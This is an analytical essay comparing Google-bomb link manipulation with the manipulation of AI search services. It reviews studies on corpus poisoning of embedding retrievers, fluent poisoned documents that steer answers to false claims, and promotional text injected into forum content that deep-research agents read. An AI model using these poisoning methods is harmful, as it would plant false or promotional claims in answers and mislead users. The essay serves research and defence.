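When a company buys links to its own site, the page usually matches the anchor text, as when links that say "mortgages" lead to a page on mortgages. In 2009, a reader complained to Cutts that a British finance site ranked on the first page for that word with 26 million links, apparently from a link-sharing network. More money was also at stake. *Topical TrustRank*, a 2006 paper on search spam, notes that most searchers look only at the first screen of results, which gives commercial sites a strong reason to get there by any means.

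One response was to ask whether the links came from anywhere reputable. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004), proposed that an expert should vet a small set of "seed" pages and that software should then spread trust outwards along their links. The step resembles PageRank. Suppose a vetted library page has a trust score of 1 and links to four pages. With the same damping constant of 0.85, each receives

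0.85 × 1/4 ≈ 0.21

If one of those pages has ten links, each page it links to receives 0.85 × 0.21/10, or about 0.02. A link farm that no trusted page links to receives nothing, no matter how many links its pages exchange.

The three researchers worked at Stanford and Yahoo and tested the method on the index of the search engine AltaVista. They reported in their abstract, reprinted in Search Engine Watch's *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, that fewer than 200 seed sites were enough to filter out spam from a significant part of the web. TrustRank would have done little about the Bush bomb, because many of the blogs were real and had links from other real sites, and an expert could easily have chosen the White House as a seed.

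In January 2005, Google, Yahoo and MSN adopted nofollow, a tag that site owners could add to a link's code so that search engines would not count the link as a vote for the page it pointed to. Blogs began adding it automatically to links in readers' comments, where spammers had been posting advertisements. Most people who joined a Google bomb placed the links in their own blog posts, and nofollow did not affect those links. In 2019 Google began treating nofollow as a hint instead of an order, and introduced separate tags for paid links and for links in user-generated content.

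Google's largest early campaign against bought and automated links was Penguin, which it launched on 24 April 2012. Google estimated that the first version affected about 3.1% of searches in English, a much larger share than the Google bomb fix, which targeted fewer than a hundred pranks. Penguin lowered the ranking of sites that had manipulated their links. Like the Google bomb detector, it ran only from time to time, so a site that had cleaned up its links had to wait for the next update to recover. The final wait, from October 2014 to September 2016, was almost two years.

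Penalties also created a risk of sabotage. As early as 2007 a reader had asked Cutts about "Google bowling", in which a company points suspicious links at a competitor to get it punished. In September 2016 Google made Penguin part of its main ranking system, where it ran continuously. Penguin then ignored bad links instead of demoting the site they pointed to, which removed the benefit of buying links and left saboteurs little to gain.

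Google took the same approach in December 2022, when it began using SpamBrain, its machine-learning system for catching spam, to neutralise unnatural links. The company said SpamBrain could identify both sites that bought links and sites that existed to pass them on. Those sites lost the credit from the links, and Google again kept the signals it used secret.

### The evidence in Google's index

All these defences except nofollow depended on seeing many links together. Someone reading one blog that called Bush a miserable failure would have seen an ordinary political insult. Google had indexed the other blogs too, including the exact words of their links and the address they all pointed to, so it could look for a pattern that no single page revealed. It could then discount the links without changing the biography or asking bloggers to remove their posts.

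Google's index also held the text of the page that a Google bomb targeted. The bombers could not edit the biography to match their phrase, so its text gave Google evidence they did not control. A company that buys links to its own page controls both the links and the text, so the main clue left is the pattern of links.

The maker of the imaginary Tarn 2 could avoid both checks by writing "the fastest kettle" on its own page and buying no links. The page would match its label, and a detector would find no suspicious pattern of links.

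## How AI search finds its pages, and what links still do

Nobody links to the Tarn 2 page, so an AI search service has to find it some other way. Google bombers relied on anchor text to match a page to words it did not contain. An AI search service could use anchor text the same way, or it could treat links more generally as a sign that a page is worth reading. Links can have different effects at different steps of retrieval.

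### Rewriting the question

AI search services rarely search for exactly what the user typed. In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined five commercial and five open-source services and found that eight of the ten clearly rewrote queries. GPT Researcher, an open-source program, usually made queries longer, while others tended to shorten them.

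Links don't influence how the model turns a question into search queries, because it writes the queries before the search engine has found any pages. But this rewriting can defeat a manipulation that depends on exact wording. If someone asks why people call the mayor a damp firework, the service might search for "mayor broken promises" and "criticism of mayor". Links that say "damp firework" would not help the mayor's page rank in either search.

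To test the effect of rewording, Chen and colleagues took queries for which spam pages had ranked on Google and entered the AI services' rewritten versions into Google. The spam page failed to appear for 98.16% of the rewritten queries. Even the most lightly edited ones brought it up less than 10% of the time. The team doesn't report how often the original queries still brought up the spam pages by then, so some of the pages may have dropped out of Google's results for other reasons.

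### The search engine behind the answer

The service sends its queries to a search engine, which may be its own or another company's. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) summarised testimony about this step in its September 2025 remedies opinion in *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case over Google's search monopoly. A Microsoft witness testified that the company's chatbot writes a query, sends it to Bing and reads the results. Witnesses also said that AI products treat search results as fact, and that Bing's ranking determines the order of citations in Microsoft's Copilot. OpenAI had so much trouble with the quality of outside search providers that it began building its own index.

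So if the search engine counts links, as Google does, they affect the answer even though the model doesn't receive them as input. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), a trial exhibit, contains notes from a conversation between Kim and the computer scientist James Allan, Google's expert witness. Kim named anchors, body and clicks as three fundamental signals. Anchors are links from one page to another, body means the terms in the page, and clicks historically meant how long a user stayed on a page before returning to the results. Google combines at least these three into a topicality score, its estimate of how relevant a page is to a query.

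The notes define an anchor as a link from one page to another and do not mention the link's words. But a Google slide reproduced in Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits* describes anchors as "What the Web says about the document", and Google's guide to its ranking systems says the company uses links between pages to work out what the pages are about. The words of the links very probably still count, since the number of links to a page can't show what the page is about.

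Links also contribute to Google's quality score, which is largely the same for every query. PageRank is one input to that score, and Kim described it as relating to a page's distance from a known good source. That description sounds closer to TrustRank than to the formula Brin and Page published in 1998. A link from a reputable site can therefore help a page across queries, whatever the link's anchor text.

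Two exhibits in the case suggested that Google also uses links to measure a page's popularity, through a signal that draws on "the number of anchors" and on visits recorded by its Chrome browser. The plaintiffs offered no testimony about the signal, so the court declined to make Google share it with competitors. Allan also discussed the possibility that a page Google had never crawled could be in the index because a crawled page linked to it. Brin and Page's prototype could also include uncrawled pages this way.

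A Google bomb would not necessarily work as it did in 2003. Kim said Google's engineers can change how a signal behaves in unusual cases, for instance after public criticism. But a bomb could reach an AI answer through ordinary search if the rewritten query kept the phrase and Google's defences missed the links.

### Matching by meaning

A search engine can also compare the meaning of a query with the meaning of a page. A neural network called an encoder turns each of them into an embedding, and the engine measures how nearly the two embeddings point in the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

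cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / (|q| × |p|)

The numbers q₁ to qₙ make up the query's embedding, and p₁ to pₙ make up the page's. The length |q| is the square root of q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ², and |p| works the same way. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the encoder gives the query "damp firework" the embedding (3, 4), the advice on storing fireworks (4, 3), and the mayor's official page (4, −3). Each embedding has a length of 5.

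- Storage advice: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- Mayor's page: (3 × 4 + 4 × (−3)) / (5 × 5) = 0/25 = 0

If the encoder reads only a page's own text, the bloggers' 300 links leave the score of the mayor's page at 0. An engine could also give the encoder the anchor text of incoming links, and the insult would then move the page's embedding towards the query. AI search companies have not disclosed whether they do this.

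The bloggers' own pages, by contrast, each contain the phrase "damp firework", probably in a sentence about the mayor, so their embeddings may lie quite close to the query's. A retriever that ignores links could return these posts attacking the mayor instead of the mayor's page.

### RankEmbed and FastSearch

Google has used embeddings in this way for years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), another exhibit of notes from a call with Allan, describes the RankEmbed model. RankEmbed embeds the query and the page separately and ranks pages by dot product, the numerator of the cosine formula. The dot product equals the cosine when both embeddings have a length of 1.

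According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, RankEmbed can find good pages even when they lack some of the query's terms. Anchor text can do much the same, as in the earlier "layoffs" example. An encoder that has learned that "layoffs" and a gentler word mean similar things can connect them without any link.

Links may still influence RankEmbed. According to Nayak's notes, its embeddings take account of unspecified "other signals" besides meaning. Google also trained the model on scores from human raters and on search logs. The logs record how people used results that links had helped to rank, so the model may have learned to favour the kinds of page that attract links.

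RankEmbed supplies the signals for FastSearch, the system that finds web pages for Google's Gemini models. The court found that FastSearch returns a shortened list of ranked results. It is faster than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are lower in quality than fully ranked results. The Gemini app gets its web results through Vertex AI, a Google Cloud service that includes FastSearch.

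AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, may depend more on links than the Gemini app does. Google's guide for site owners describes them as rooted in its "core Search ranking and quality systems", which use links. If that description and the court's are both accurate, a page with many links pointing to it has a bigger advantage in an AI Overview than in the Gemini app. Nobody outside Google has measured the difference.

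The evidence conflicts on how well RankEmbed handles rare queries. According to the notes from 2025, it "can perform poorly for tail queries", which few people enter. But the court, citing Nayak's earlier trial testimony, found that RankEmbed particularly helped Google with these queries. Both could be true if RankEmbed improved on Google's older methods but remained weaker on rare queries than on common ones. This matters for manipulation because many low-competition queries are also rare.

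Rare queries are also hard for OpenAI because it might not know that an obscure source exists. Its witness, Nick Turley, testified that the company wanted its own index to answer 80% of queries and that the remaining 20% were much harder for this reason. Links can help because crawlers follow them to discover pages. A single link from a site that crawlers visit often could determine whether the Tarn 2 page enters an index at all, whatever the link's anchor text.

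### Reranking and selection

A reranker then reorders the retrieved pages by criteria that companies mostly keep secret. Among pages that appeared both on Google and in AI services, Chen and colleagues compared those that had moved up with those that had moved down. The pages that rose had their text broken into 19% more pieces, with 19% more images and other media and 15% more links to other pages on the same site. The number of links to outside sites made no reliable difference.

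The team counted only links *on* the page, so the comparison can't show whether rerankers use links *to* the page, which are the ones that act as votes. The comparison also shows only a correlation. A page with many internal links often belongs to a large, well-organised site, and the reranker may have responded to something else about the site.

Even a reranker that ignored links would choose from candidates that links had helped to select.

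### How often AI search and ordinary search agree

In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) found very little agreement between the sources AI search services use and those on an ordinary results page, which suggests that the services do more than summarise the top results. In December 2025 they ran 11,500 queries through Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the sources for the 7,439 queries where all three returned any.

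They measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, the number of pages in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of ten pages that share three contain 17 different pages, so their similarity is 3/17, or about 0.18. That was also the average similarity between AI Overviews and Google Search. Gemini and Google Search averaged 0.16, and AI Overviews and Gemini only 0.11, although Google makes all three. A measure that gives more weight to the top of each list produced slightly higher scores, from 0.15 to 0.23.

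The similarity between AI Overviews and Google Search varied somewhat with the type of query. It was 0.24 on debate questions, such as whether the law should protect a particular right, and 0.08 on short product searches.

AI Overviews may still rely on Google's ranking despite the low overlap, because the team compared their sources only with the first page of results for the user's original query. An overview may have used a page that ranked first for one of its rewritten queries and 30th for the original. Some of the disagreement is also random, because AI Overviews were less consistent than ordinary search when the team ran the same query twice. But the low overlap means that a manipulator can't judge a page's chances in AI search from its Google ranking, and a page that ranks poorly there may still become a source.

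### Old spam techniques in new search services

Chen and colleagues also carried out the most direct test of whether manipulation that works on a search engine carries over to AI search. They entered 11,800 keywords into Google, some relating to illegal goods or content and some taken from popular searches, and saved the top 50 results for each. Automated classifiers then looked for five spam techniques:

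- **Semantic confusion** mixes copied, legitimate text with illicit advertising.
- **Redirection** uses a weakness in a reputable site to forward visitors somewhere else.
- **Cloaking** shows a search engine's crawler different content from what visitors see.
- **Keyword stuffing** fills a page with popular search terms.
- **Link farms** connect large numbers of poor sites to make them look important.

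The team selected 200 examples of each, for a total of 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a query and a spam page that Google had returned for it. They then submitted every query three times to nine AI search services, four commercial (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Komo) and five open-source (Open WebUI, Khoj, Storm, Perplexica and GPT Researcher). They left out AI Overviews because they did not appear consistently. An attack counted as successful if the spam page appeared among the answer's sources, so the test measured citations rather than mentions.

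The table gives the average share of spam pages stopped at each stage, out of those that got that far.

| Technique | Before any search | During retrieval | While writing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic confusion | 24.0% | 95.4% | 88.0% |
| Redirection | 11.7% | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Cloaking | 19.8% | 97.6% | 91.7% |
| Keyword stuffing | 9.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Link farms | 13.3% | 98.7% | 79.2% |
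| All techniques | 15.7% | 98.2% | 85.2% |

Overall, the services kept out 99.78% of the spam, mostly by never retrieving it. The worst single result was Komo's on the semantic confusion pages. It retrieved 17% of them and cited about a quarter of those, so roughly 9 of the 200 ended up as sources. If each pair counts once, the percentages imply that only four link-farm pages got through across all nine services, two at Komo and one each at Perplexity and Storm.

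The published average of 98.2% for spam blocked at retrieval works out only if ChatGPT and Gemini, which did not show the pages they retrieved, are counted as blocking all of it. The other seven services average 97.7%. ChatGPT cited none of the spam, but it did not search the web for 75.8% of the queries. In about 30% of those cases it refused on safety grounds, and in the rest it treated the keywords as a statement instead of a search. That misreading would not protect someone who asked a full question.

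A bigger problem is that the team chose only pages that had already succeeded on Google, so Google's own failure rate in this test is 100% by design. Another search engine would probably have left out many of the same pages without any AI, because it ranks pages differently. Google itself usually dropped them when the researchers changed the query. A page that had ranked 45th would also have had little chance with a service that reads ten or twenty results. The study shows convincingly that spam tuned to one Google query rarely gets through to AI search, but it can't show that AI search resists spam better than an ordinary search engine does.

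The test also provides little evidence about anchor text, because none of its links misdescribed their target. The team identified a link farm partly by checking whether a site's links changed between two visits, which is a sign of automatically generated pages. Blogs run by hundreds of real people who agreed to link with the same phrase would not show that sign.

### Pages written for AI search

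For a second experiment, the same team built 450 websites, each promoting an invented brand of the same kind of product. The team divided the sites into nine groups of 50. One group was unmodified, another used semantic confusion, and the other seven each used a technique designed for AI search. In one group, the 50 sites all linked to each other. The researchers asked the AI services for product recommendations ten times, telling them to search only the domain that hosted the test sites. ChatGPT and Gemini refused to open the pages, which left seven services.

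Each result is a group's share of the test pages that a service retrieved. The nine groups were the same size, so each would get 11.1% if the techniques made no difference. The interlinked sites got less than that at all seven services (2.2% to 10.4%) and beat the unmodified sites at only three. Pages with shorter paragraphs had the largest share at five services, reaching 65.2% at GPT Researcher. Pages that included likely rewritten queries got between 7.6% and 27.3%, more than twice the share of the unmodified pages at four services.

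PageRank would also give little weight to links among 50 new sites that nobody else links to. Still, the contrast suggests that a manipulator whose page is already being considered for an answer gains more from editing its text than from arranging links.

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as showing that manipulation aimed at the language model succeeds where older spam techniques fail. The two experiments do not support such a direct comparison, because the old spam had to compete with the whole web, while the new pages competed only with each other. Nobody knows how many of the 450 sites would have appeared if the services could have searched anywhere.

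### Passages that sit close to many queries

Embedding retrieval has a counterpart to the Google bomb that researchers call corpus poisoning, the corpus being the collection of documents a retriever searches. A manipulator can write a single passage whose embedding lies close to those of many different queries, whereas Google bombers used many links to attach one page to one phrase.

The two-number example shows why one passage can serve several queries. Suppose the embedding of "damp firework" is (3, 4) and that of "firework won't light" is (4, 3). A passage at (1, 1) lies between them, and its similarity to each is

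(1 × 3 + 1 × 4) / (√2 × 5) ≈ 0.99

A passage aimed exactly at one of the queries would score 1 for that query and 0.96 for the other. The passage in the middle would score close to 1 for both. Its scores fall as the queries become less alike, so one passage can't easily match questions about both fireworks and kettles.

Zhong and colleagues published a well-known version of the attack in 2023. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) describes how their software replaced words in a passage to bring its embedding closer to those of the target queries, without trying to keep the text readable. GASLITE, a later method, kept the text fluent. Both targeted only retrieval, while PoisonedRAG and other methods also try to control the model's answer.

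Qian developed a method for writing poisoned documents that are meant to be retrieved, sound natural and lead the model to a chosen false answer, and tested it with one such document for each question. In a collection of 361,000 passages, the poisoned document was among the first ten results for 84.6% of questions, and the model endorsed the false answer for 57.5%. With 8.8 million passages from another dataset, the figures were 81.3% and 54.8%. If the false answers came only from retrieved documents, P(mention given retrieved) was about two-thirds in both tests, counting an endorsement as a mention.

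Each of these documents targeted one question, so the results don't measure how many questions a single passage could capture. They do show that readable text can work. In a small study, people rated 78% of Qian's passages as likely to survive human review, compared with 12% of those made with Zhong and colleagues' method.

A manipulator may not do as well on the open web, for several reasons. Liu and colleagues point out that poisoning researchers assume the attacker can write directly to the collection the system searches. An ordinary publisher has to wait for a crawler to find the page and for the search engine to index it, and Google tries to keep spam out of its index.

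The attacker in Qian's main tests could also inspect the retriever and tune the text to it, which a publisher can't do with RankEmbed. But documents tuned to one retriever still reached the top ten 64.7% of the time, on average, with retrievers Qian had not used to make them, including some commercial models.

The web is also far larger than any of the test collections. In Qian's largest test, a sampled evaluation based on 21 million passages, the poisoned document reached the top ten for 74.2% of questions. According to a Google document cited by the court, the company narrows about a trillion links to about 100 billion for possible indexing, nearly 5,000 times the number of passages in Qian's test. But a larger collection makes a poisoned page harder to retrieve only if it adds pages that fit the query better than the poisoned page does. For a query that few pages match well, the web may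 contain no more strong competitors than a small collection does.

A live service can also rewrite the question, which moves the query's embedding away from the one the attacker prepared for. A passage close to many phrasings of the question should still be retrieved more reliably than one tuned to a single phrasing. Google bombs did not have this tolerance for rewording, because their links counted only for the words they contained.

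### Links that an agent chooses to follow

Some AI systems go beyond search results and browse the web themselves. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) describes how these web agents work. Software captures the current page as a screenshot, HTML code, or an accessibility tree, which is a simplified outline of the page's contents. A language model reads the captured page and chooses an action, such as clicking or scrolling. The software carries out the action, and the process repeats.

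The model in *BrowserAgent* (2025) receives an accessibility tree in which every element has an identifier, and it outputs the identifier of the element to click. *WebWalker* (2025) presents an agent that looks for information by reasoning over the HTML of a page's buttons. In both designs, the model must choose where to go before it has seen the next page.

A link normally appears in an accessibility tree under its visible words, so the anchor text reaches the model directly. It may be the best clue to where the link leads. The wording probably affects which link the agent chooses, but no published experiment seems to have tested this by changing a link's words, keeping its target the same and counting the clicks.

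Any such effect would work differently from a Google bomb. The agent sees only the links on the page it is reading, so 299 other blogs with the same link have no effect unless it visits them too. If it clicks on "damp firework", it reaches the mayor's official page, which doesn't mention fireworks. The insult could still appear in its answer, because the agent has already read it on the blog.

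## Controlled tests of many pages against one well-placed page

Every blog that joined a Google bomb added a little to the target's score. Someone who wants to influence AI answers could similarly publish the same claim on many pages, or could put a single page on a site that AI search already cites. Liu and colleagues at Fudan University compared the two approaches on live services in the spring of 2026.

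### The sites that AI search prefers

The team first had to find out which sites the services cite. In March 2026 they put 120 questions in Chinese and English to ten services: ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity, and the Chinese services Doubao, Wenxin, Yuanbao, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. The questions asked for product recommendations, technical details, news and opinions. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains.

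All ten services favored some sources over others, but to widely varying degrees. The 20 most-cited domains received 70.8% of the citations at Wenxin, which belongs to the search company Baidu, and 20.5% at DeepSeek. Wenxin gave a fifth of its citations to one site, Baidu's self-publishing platform Baijiahao.

The services also differed in which sites they cited most. The average Jaccard similarity between two services' top-20 lists was 0.201, which corresponds to about seven shared sites. Ownership explains some of the differences. Sites owned by Baidu received 24.4% of the citations from its Wenxin service, 13.7 times their share at the other services. The links to the Bush biography eventually affected results at Google, Yahoo and Ask Jeeves, but a post on Baijiahao would probably have reached only Wenxin's users, since none of the other nine services cited that site.

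Ordinary users could publish on an average of 12.7 of each service's top 20 domains. To test how easy publishing was, the team picked 22 platforms connected with frequently cited sites, tried to open three accounts on each and submitted up to 20 harmless posts per account. They rated the barriers to both joining and posting as low or medium on 15 of the 22 platforms.

Reddit received 572 citations, more than YouTube or Baijiahao, and anyone with an email address could join. But it was harder to use than most platforms because posting required "karma", a score that depends on other users' votes, and the risk of deletion was high.

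### One article against twenty or forty

For the placement test, the team wrote two travel articles about each of five obscure destinations. They published one on a publishing platform that the services often cited and the other, at the same time, on a platform that the services rarely or never cited. The two articles had the same structure and length but made different claims, so the team could tell which one an answer had used.

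In all five pairs, the article on the preferred platform was the first that any service cited or repeated. If placement made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 32.

The team then added posts on the less-cited platforms until at least one service cited or repeated one of them. The most successful of these platforms, which had received three citations in the whole March survey, needed 20 posts. Forty posts on the least successful, a self-hosted WordPress site, received no citation within a week.

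These numbers don't show how many poorly placed posts equal one well-placed article. The 20 posts produced a first citation or mention, which is far short of everything the preferred article achieved. The earliest posts had also been online for some time when the team added the last one, so time online may explain part of the result.

The paper is also inconsistent about the articles' stances. Its main text calls them counterbalanced, but the appendix lists favourable claims on the preferred platform and unfavourable ones on the other for all five destinations. A service that favoured upbeat travel writing could have produced part of the result, but tone alone is unlikely to explain why 40 posts went uncited for a week.

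Indexing is a better candidate, and Liu and colleagues list indexing delays among the factors they did not separate from the choice of platform. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues varied indexing directly in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026). They created 56 topics with little reliable material on the web, published one page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them.

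The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of all tests. The rate was 42.3% for pages on an established domain or on a new domain that the team had got indexed manually. The remaining pages were on new domains that search engines had to find on their own. If the tests were split evenly among the three kinds of domain, the rate for this last kind was about 8%.

A single page outside the preferred sites can succeed if a search engine has indexed it. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's AI and ChatGPT repeated a BBC journalist's false hot-dog-eating claim less than a day after he posted it on his little-visited personal site. A preferred platform probably helps partly because crawlers visit it constantly, so the manipulator doesn't have to get a new site indexed.

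### More articles on one preferred site

Liu and colleagues also tested whether publishing more articles helps when they are all on a preferred site. They invented six pieces of equipment for a powered exoskeleton, such as a liquid-cooled bodysuit, and published 1, 2, 5, 10, 15 or 20 articles about each on Sohu, a Chinese web portal. They then put five questions about each invention to all ten services. The single article received 24 citations, and the sets of 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 articles received 61, 65, 80, 98 and 128.

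With 20 times as many articles, there were 5.3 times as many citations, so the average per article fell from 24 to 6.4. Links also had diminishing returns in Google's 1998 design.

The number of affected answers must have grown far less than the number of citations, because an answer that links to four of the articles counts as four citations. With only one article available, the 24 citations came from 24 answers. If the team asked each question once, there were 50 answers per invention. For the invention with 20 articles, ChatGPT, Qwen and Google AI cited none of them, which leaves at most 35 answers from the other seven services. So the number of answers with a citation rose by less than half, from 24 to at most 35.

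A more serious problem is that the team tested each number of articles on a different invented topic and published the sets at different times. They used separate topics because adding articles to one topic would have given the earlier ones more time to enter search indexes. But some topics may be easier than others. When the same team published three posts about each of ten other invented topics, the share of answers citing them ranged from 0% to 58.1%.

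Six topics would fall in rising order by chance only once in 720 tries, so volume probably helped. But the size of its effect can't be separated from the effects of the topics and publication dates. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no relation in a commercial network between the number of articles promoting a client and how often AI answers named that client.

### Invented concepts, opinions and products

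In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues published 27 articles on three topics across nine publishing platforms and questioned the ten services daily for a week. The topics were an invented engineering concept called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented split keyboard, and the much-discussed question of whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Over the week, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited at least one of the articles, and 7.5% contained a mention.

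For each topic, the team counts a service's answers only from the day it first cites an article about that topic, and leaves out services that never do. This excludes the time services take to discover the articles, but it also produces higher rates, which the team warns against comparing with those for the full week. The last column below gives a rough full-week citation rate for each topic, assuming each accounted for a third of the 1,004 answers.

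| Topic | Services that cited an article | Citation rate after first citation | Mention rate after first citation | Estimated citation rate, full week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% | 39% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% | 9% |

The invented concept, unlike the opinion topic, resembles the rare phrases that Google bombs relied on. Nothing on the web competed with the team's articles about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, while the articles about programmers had to compete with years of existing discussion.

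The keyboard's name was just as new as the protocol's, yet the articles about it had much less effect. A likely reason is that the questions were about which keyboard would suit a situation, how products compared and what to buy, and a service could answer these from pages about real keyboards. A newly invented name therefore doesn't guarantee low competition for a query, because other pages may still be able to answer the question.

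However, there was only one topic of each kind, and the team did not isolate a cause. Their follow-up with ten more invented topics suggests that the keyboard may have been unusually weak. One of the new topics, a smart-home device, appeared in 16.7% of all answers to questions about it. Each topic had one post on Sohu, one on YouTube and one on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. Nine of the ten topics received at least one citation or mention. Over the full week, 32.4% of 2,100 answers cited a post and 28.8% contained a mention.

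The exception was a scented storage box. The services apparently misread its name or rewrote it into something else, so they searched for the wrong pages, and a page about the box didn't benefit from having no competitors.

Gaps in the available information may also matter more than volume for political material. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argued in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that chatbots referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation because of such gaps rather than deliberate manipulation.

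A low-competition query is easier to influence, but usually few people ask it. Guerra and colleagues assume that something has already prompted the user to ask, such as a forum post urging parents to look up an unfamiliar supplement. Their 31% is therefore a success rate among people who ask about the right topic, and it doesn't measure how many people would ask. Google bombers had the same problem with obscure phrases, although news coverage gave people a reason to try the search.

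### Citations to deleted pages

Liu and colleagues deleted their 27 articles after day 11 and kept asking questions until day 15. ByteDance's Doubao began citing the articles about the invented concept on day 1 and still cited them after the deletion, on days 12 to 15. Qwen cited the keyboard articles before the deletion, and Yuanbao and Doubao cited them afterwards instead. Citations for the opinion topic had disappeared by day 12.

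The team suspects that the services were using stored copies of the pages or outdated search indexes. It observed them for only four days, so it can't say how long this lasts. But the results show that a moderator who removes a planted post can't count on its claim disappearing from AI answers straight away. In the meantime, a user who follows the citation to check the claim may find the page gone.

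Google bombs lasted for years, but for a different reason. The bloggers' links and the target page usually stayed online, so Google kept finding the evidence that had produced the ranking.

### Thirteen words on a page that keeps coming up

A manipulator who adds text to a page that AI systems already retrieve doesn't have to wait for a new page to be discovered. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech studied this method in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). Deep-research agents run many searches for one question and write a long report with sources. The team put 176 questions to three open-source agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink). The questions were in 11 groups, each covering one subject in varied wording. Subjects included cancelling Comcast's Xfinity internet service, antivirus software and Mexican restaurants near Austin.

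The team measured how dependably an agent returns to a page:

recurrence of a page = questions in the group for which the agent retrieves the page / all questions in the group

OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison group. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 question groups had a page with user-generated content that came up for two or more questions. Someone who adds a comment to such a page doesn't need to predict how users will phrase the question or how the agent will rewrite it.

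Zhang and colleagues used software that intercepted the agents' search results and added promotional text whenever a chosen page appeared, so they posted nothing on the live web. In the main test, they added about 13 words to the short extract that a search engine shows with each result. One addition recommended an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, and the agent's report then listed it among real restaurants in Austin. In another test, they added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads.

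In the table, exposure is the share of runs in which the search returned the altered text. Only the last column is restricted to those runs.

| Altered text | Agent | Exposure | Mention rate, all runs | Mention rate, exposed runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract from one page | Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| Extract from one page | STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| Extract from one page | OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
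| Extracts from three pages | Co-STORM | 66.1% | 40.9% | 61.9% |
| Extracts from three pages | STORM | 87.5% | 45.8% | 52.4% |
| Extracts from three pages | OmniThink | 78.7% | 32.8% | 41.7% |
| Three full threads | Co-STORM | 35.7% | 18.8% | 52.5% |
| Three full threads | STORM | 75.6% | 30.7% | 40.6% |
| Three full threads | OmniThink | 61.7% | 18.3% | 29.7% |

The names were invented and never appeared without exposure, so the overall mention rate is the exposure rate multiplied by the mention rate in exposed runs. For STORM with one altered page, this is 0.762 × 0.486 ≈ 0.37. The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the added text, but the detailed results show that these are mention rates in exposed runs. Across all runs with one altered page, 22–37% of reports mentioned the invented name.

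Comparing one altered page with three is a cleaner test of the effect of page count than the Sohu experiment, because the questions stayed the same. Tripling the number of altered pages raised the overall mention rate by between 23% and 51%, depending on the agent. The second and third pages were bound to add less because the team had started with the page that came up most often. Altering every retrieved page from one forum or subreddit (a Reddit community) increased OmniThink's exposure to 86.4%, but its overall mention rate was 20.0%, slightly lower than with a single page.

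Many of these questions had plenty of competition. A Google bomb would have needed to outrank every established page about Austin's Mexican restaurants to reach first place, whereas an AI answer can include an invented restaurant without displacing any real ones.

Results still varied by subject. No run about weight-loss supplements returned altered text, because hardly any UGC page recurred in those searches. An invented cryptocurrency appeared in 0–30% of exposed runs, depending on the agent. The team also ran Co-STORM on a more varied set of 460 supplement questions adapted from Reddit posts. Only 21.5% of those runs were exposed, and the overall mention rate was 10%, although the rate among exposed runs was 46.5%, close to the earlier result. A page that dominates one narrow subject may therefore reach few questions on a broader one.

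The simulation gives the manipulator several advantages. A real comment would have to survive moderation and enter the search index. For the short-extract test, the search engine would also have to select the comment's text for an extract of about 25 words from the whole thread. The full-thread test removes this last advantage, and its overall mention rates were a third to just over half lower than those with three altered extracts. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may treat the added text differently.

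The researchers could not run the attack on commercial agents without posting false material publicly, so they only counted citations. User-generated content accounted for 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 3 of 748 (0.4%) from OpenAI Deep Research. A manipulator may therefore find a recurring Reddit thread useful for reaching one company's agent but of little use for reaching another's.

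### What a place on a cited site provides

The benefit of a prominent site seems to come mostly from retrieval. *What Drives AI Citations?* found that websites one standard deviation higher in authority received 21–30% more citations, but this was because more of their pages were cited. With the number of cited pages held constant, the relationship became slightly negative. This is only a correlation, but it gives no reason to expect every page on an authoritative site to get extra citations.

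The language model may also favor some sources over others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that showing or hiding the names of news sources substantially changed which articles models selected. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts from invented sources. Most models preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. This kind of preference does not easily explain Reddit's many citations, so they probably result more from how often searches return its threads.

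In Schuster and colleagues' tests, repeating a claim from less credible sources could reverse the preference for more credible ones. The number of pages can therefore still matter once several reach the model, even if one well-placed page is a more efficient way to reach it.

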